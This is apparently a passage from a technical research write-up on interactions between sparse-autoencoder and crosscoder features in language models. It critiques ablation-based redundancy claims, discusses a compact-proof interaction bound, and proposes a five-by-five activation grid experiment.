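In Llama-3.2-1B, one feature responds to words starting with J. It has a synergy of about +0.156 with a feature for given names and about −0.375 with a feature for the name "Jacob". Chen and colleagues suggest that the J feature amplifies the given-name feature. This is plausible for a name like Jacob, but amplification is a claim about degree, and a threshold that both features must reach together could give the same +0.156. They interpret the negative score as redundancy, or possibly as one feature suppressing the other's contribution.

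The synergy test helps when the number of features is small. One task was to predict who receives something in a sentence with two names. On this task in Llama, with 50 features per prompt, FAP-Synergy reduced the divergence from the original model's predictions to 1.22 from 1.33, about the same as the gradient ranking achieved with 75 features. With 200 features, the two methods did equally well.

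Chen and colleagues also found that removing one feature usually did nothing. In Llama, only about 255 of the roughly 4,200 active features per prompt had any effect when removed alone. They attribute this to redundancy. A two-feature OR behaves this way, since removing either feature when both are present leaves the output unchanged.

#### Why removal effects are easy to misread

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from a biology model in pairs and triples. The combined effect averaged 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triples. For triples, it was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once.

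This conclusion does not follow, because such a gate would produce the same pattern. In a two-feature AND with both features present, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is half the sum of the separate effects. In an OR, removing one feature does nothing, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum. If the removals lower the output, a combined effect smaller than the sum means a positive mixed difference, which is a synergy.

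Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that followed the pattern of an OR. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength produced instructions filled with invented codes in some answers. Suppressing five other groups of three features, matched for strength, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although it damaged the text in other ways.

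#### The crosscoder study

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from compact proofs. These are short proofs that a network performs at least as well as some bound, and they rely on an understanding of its workings to avoid checking every input. The derivation looks at each neuron in a layer and works as follows:

1. Find the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input.
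2. Approximate the neuron's output from that feature alone.
3. Bound the error caused by leaving out each of the other features.

The bound for a feature $j$ at neuron $k$ is its interaction with the dominant feature $i$:

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k \rVert}{N}\,\lvert u_j c_{jk} \rvert,$$

where $u_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $c_{jk}$ is its effect on the neuron's input per unit of activation, $w_k$ holds the neuron's output weights and $N$ adjusts for the scale of the layer.

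Because the measure is a bound, it can be positive when no interaction exists. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias. The neuron outputs 2 with only the first feature, 1 with only the second, and 3 with both, so the mixed difference is $3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0$, but the measure gives the weaker feature a positive score. The formula includes the activation only as a multiplier, so as long as the same feature stays dominant, halving the other feature's activation halves the measured interaction, even if the neuron has a threshold.

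The experiments used a small language model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all the other features. In the model's second layer, they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered when the penalty was moderate, and 10% when there was no penalty. Stronger penalties made the reconstruction itself much worse.

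As a check, they calculated Shapley-Taylor indices for the features at each neuron, with every feature either at its actual activation or removed. Removing features according to these indices gave similar results. The penalty also moved contributions from pairs to single features. Since the story-writing model did not change, this agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that the choice of features affects how much they interact.

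*Interactions between crosscoder features* notes that no one had previously applied standard interaction indices to SAE or crosscoder features. No published study appears to have applied a multichoice or fuzzy interaction index to a network's activations either.

### A five-by-five grid for one pair

Such a study could start with two SAE features and one prompt:

1. Choose a full level for each feature, such as the 95th percentile of its non-zero activations.
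2. Set each feature to 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 of its full level, which gives 25 combinations.
3. For each combination, leave the rest of the layer's activation unchanged, run the remaining layers and record the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one next word to another.
4. Calculate the mixed difference in each of the 16 cells.
5. Report the cells with their signed total, their absolute total and the mixed difference of the four corners.

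If the two features fed into the two-unit network, with a full level of 2, the cells would be:

| | $x_2$: 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only the two features vary, the signed total always equals the corner reading, so it serves as a check on the arithmetic. The new information is in the absolute total and the cells. The next table compares the readings for five possible responses.

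| Output | Corners | Signed total | Absolute total | Non-zero cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Two-unit network | 0 | 0 | 2 | Two of +0.5 at low levels, two of −0.5 at high levels |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | Four of 0.5, where the levels are equal |
| $x_1x_2/2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | All 16, each 0.125 |
| $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2-2)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | Four of 0.5, along the other diagonal |

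The last three outputs have the same corners and the same totals. The minimum is what the Choquet integral predicts from those corners, the product is what the multilinear extension predicts, and the last is a single ReLU unit. The pattern of cells can therefore show which of the three, if any, describes how the two features combine. Comparing the 21 outputs away from the corners with these predictions would also test the fourth premise.

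As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's output with a linear function of the activation, for which every interaction should be zero. The same control would be useful here because it would reveal mistakes in the procedure and some of the rounding error. Rounding error matters because each cell combines four outputs that may be nearly equal.

The researchers should also count how often ordinary text puts the two features in each cell, since an interaction at levels that never occur together matters little in practice. They should also keep the results for each prompt, because averaging over prompts can cancel interactions of opposite sign, just as averaging over cells can.

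Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so a full set of grids takes 3,000 model runs per prompt, about eight times as many as Ma and colleagues used. This is practical for a small model. The grids hold the other 14 features at their actual activations, so testing how a pair's pattern depends on those features would require repeating some grids with them set to randomly chosen levels.
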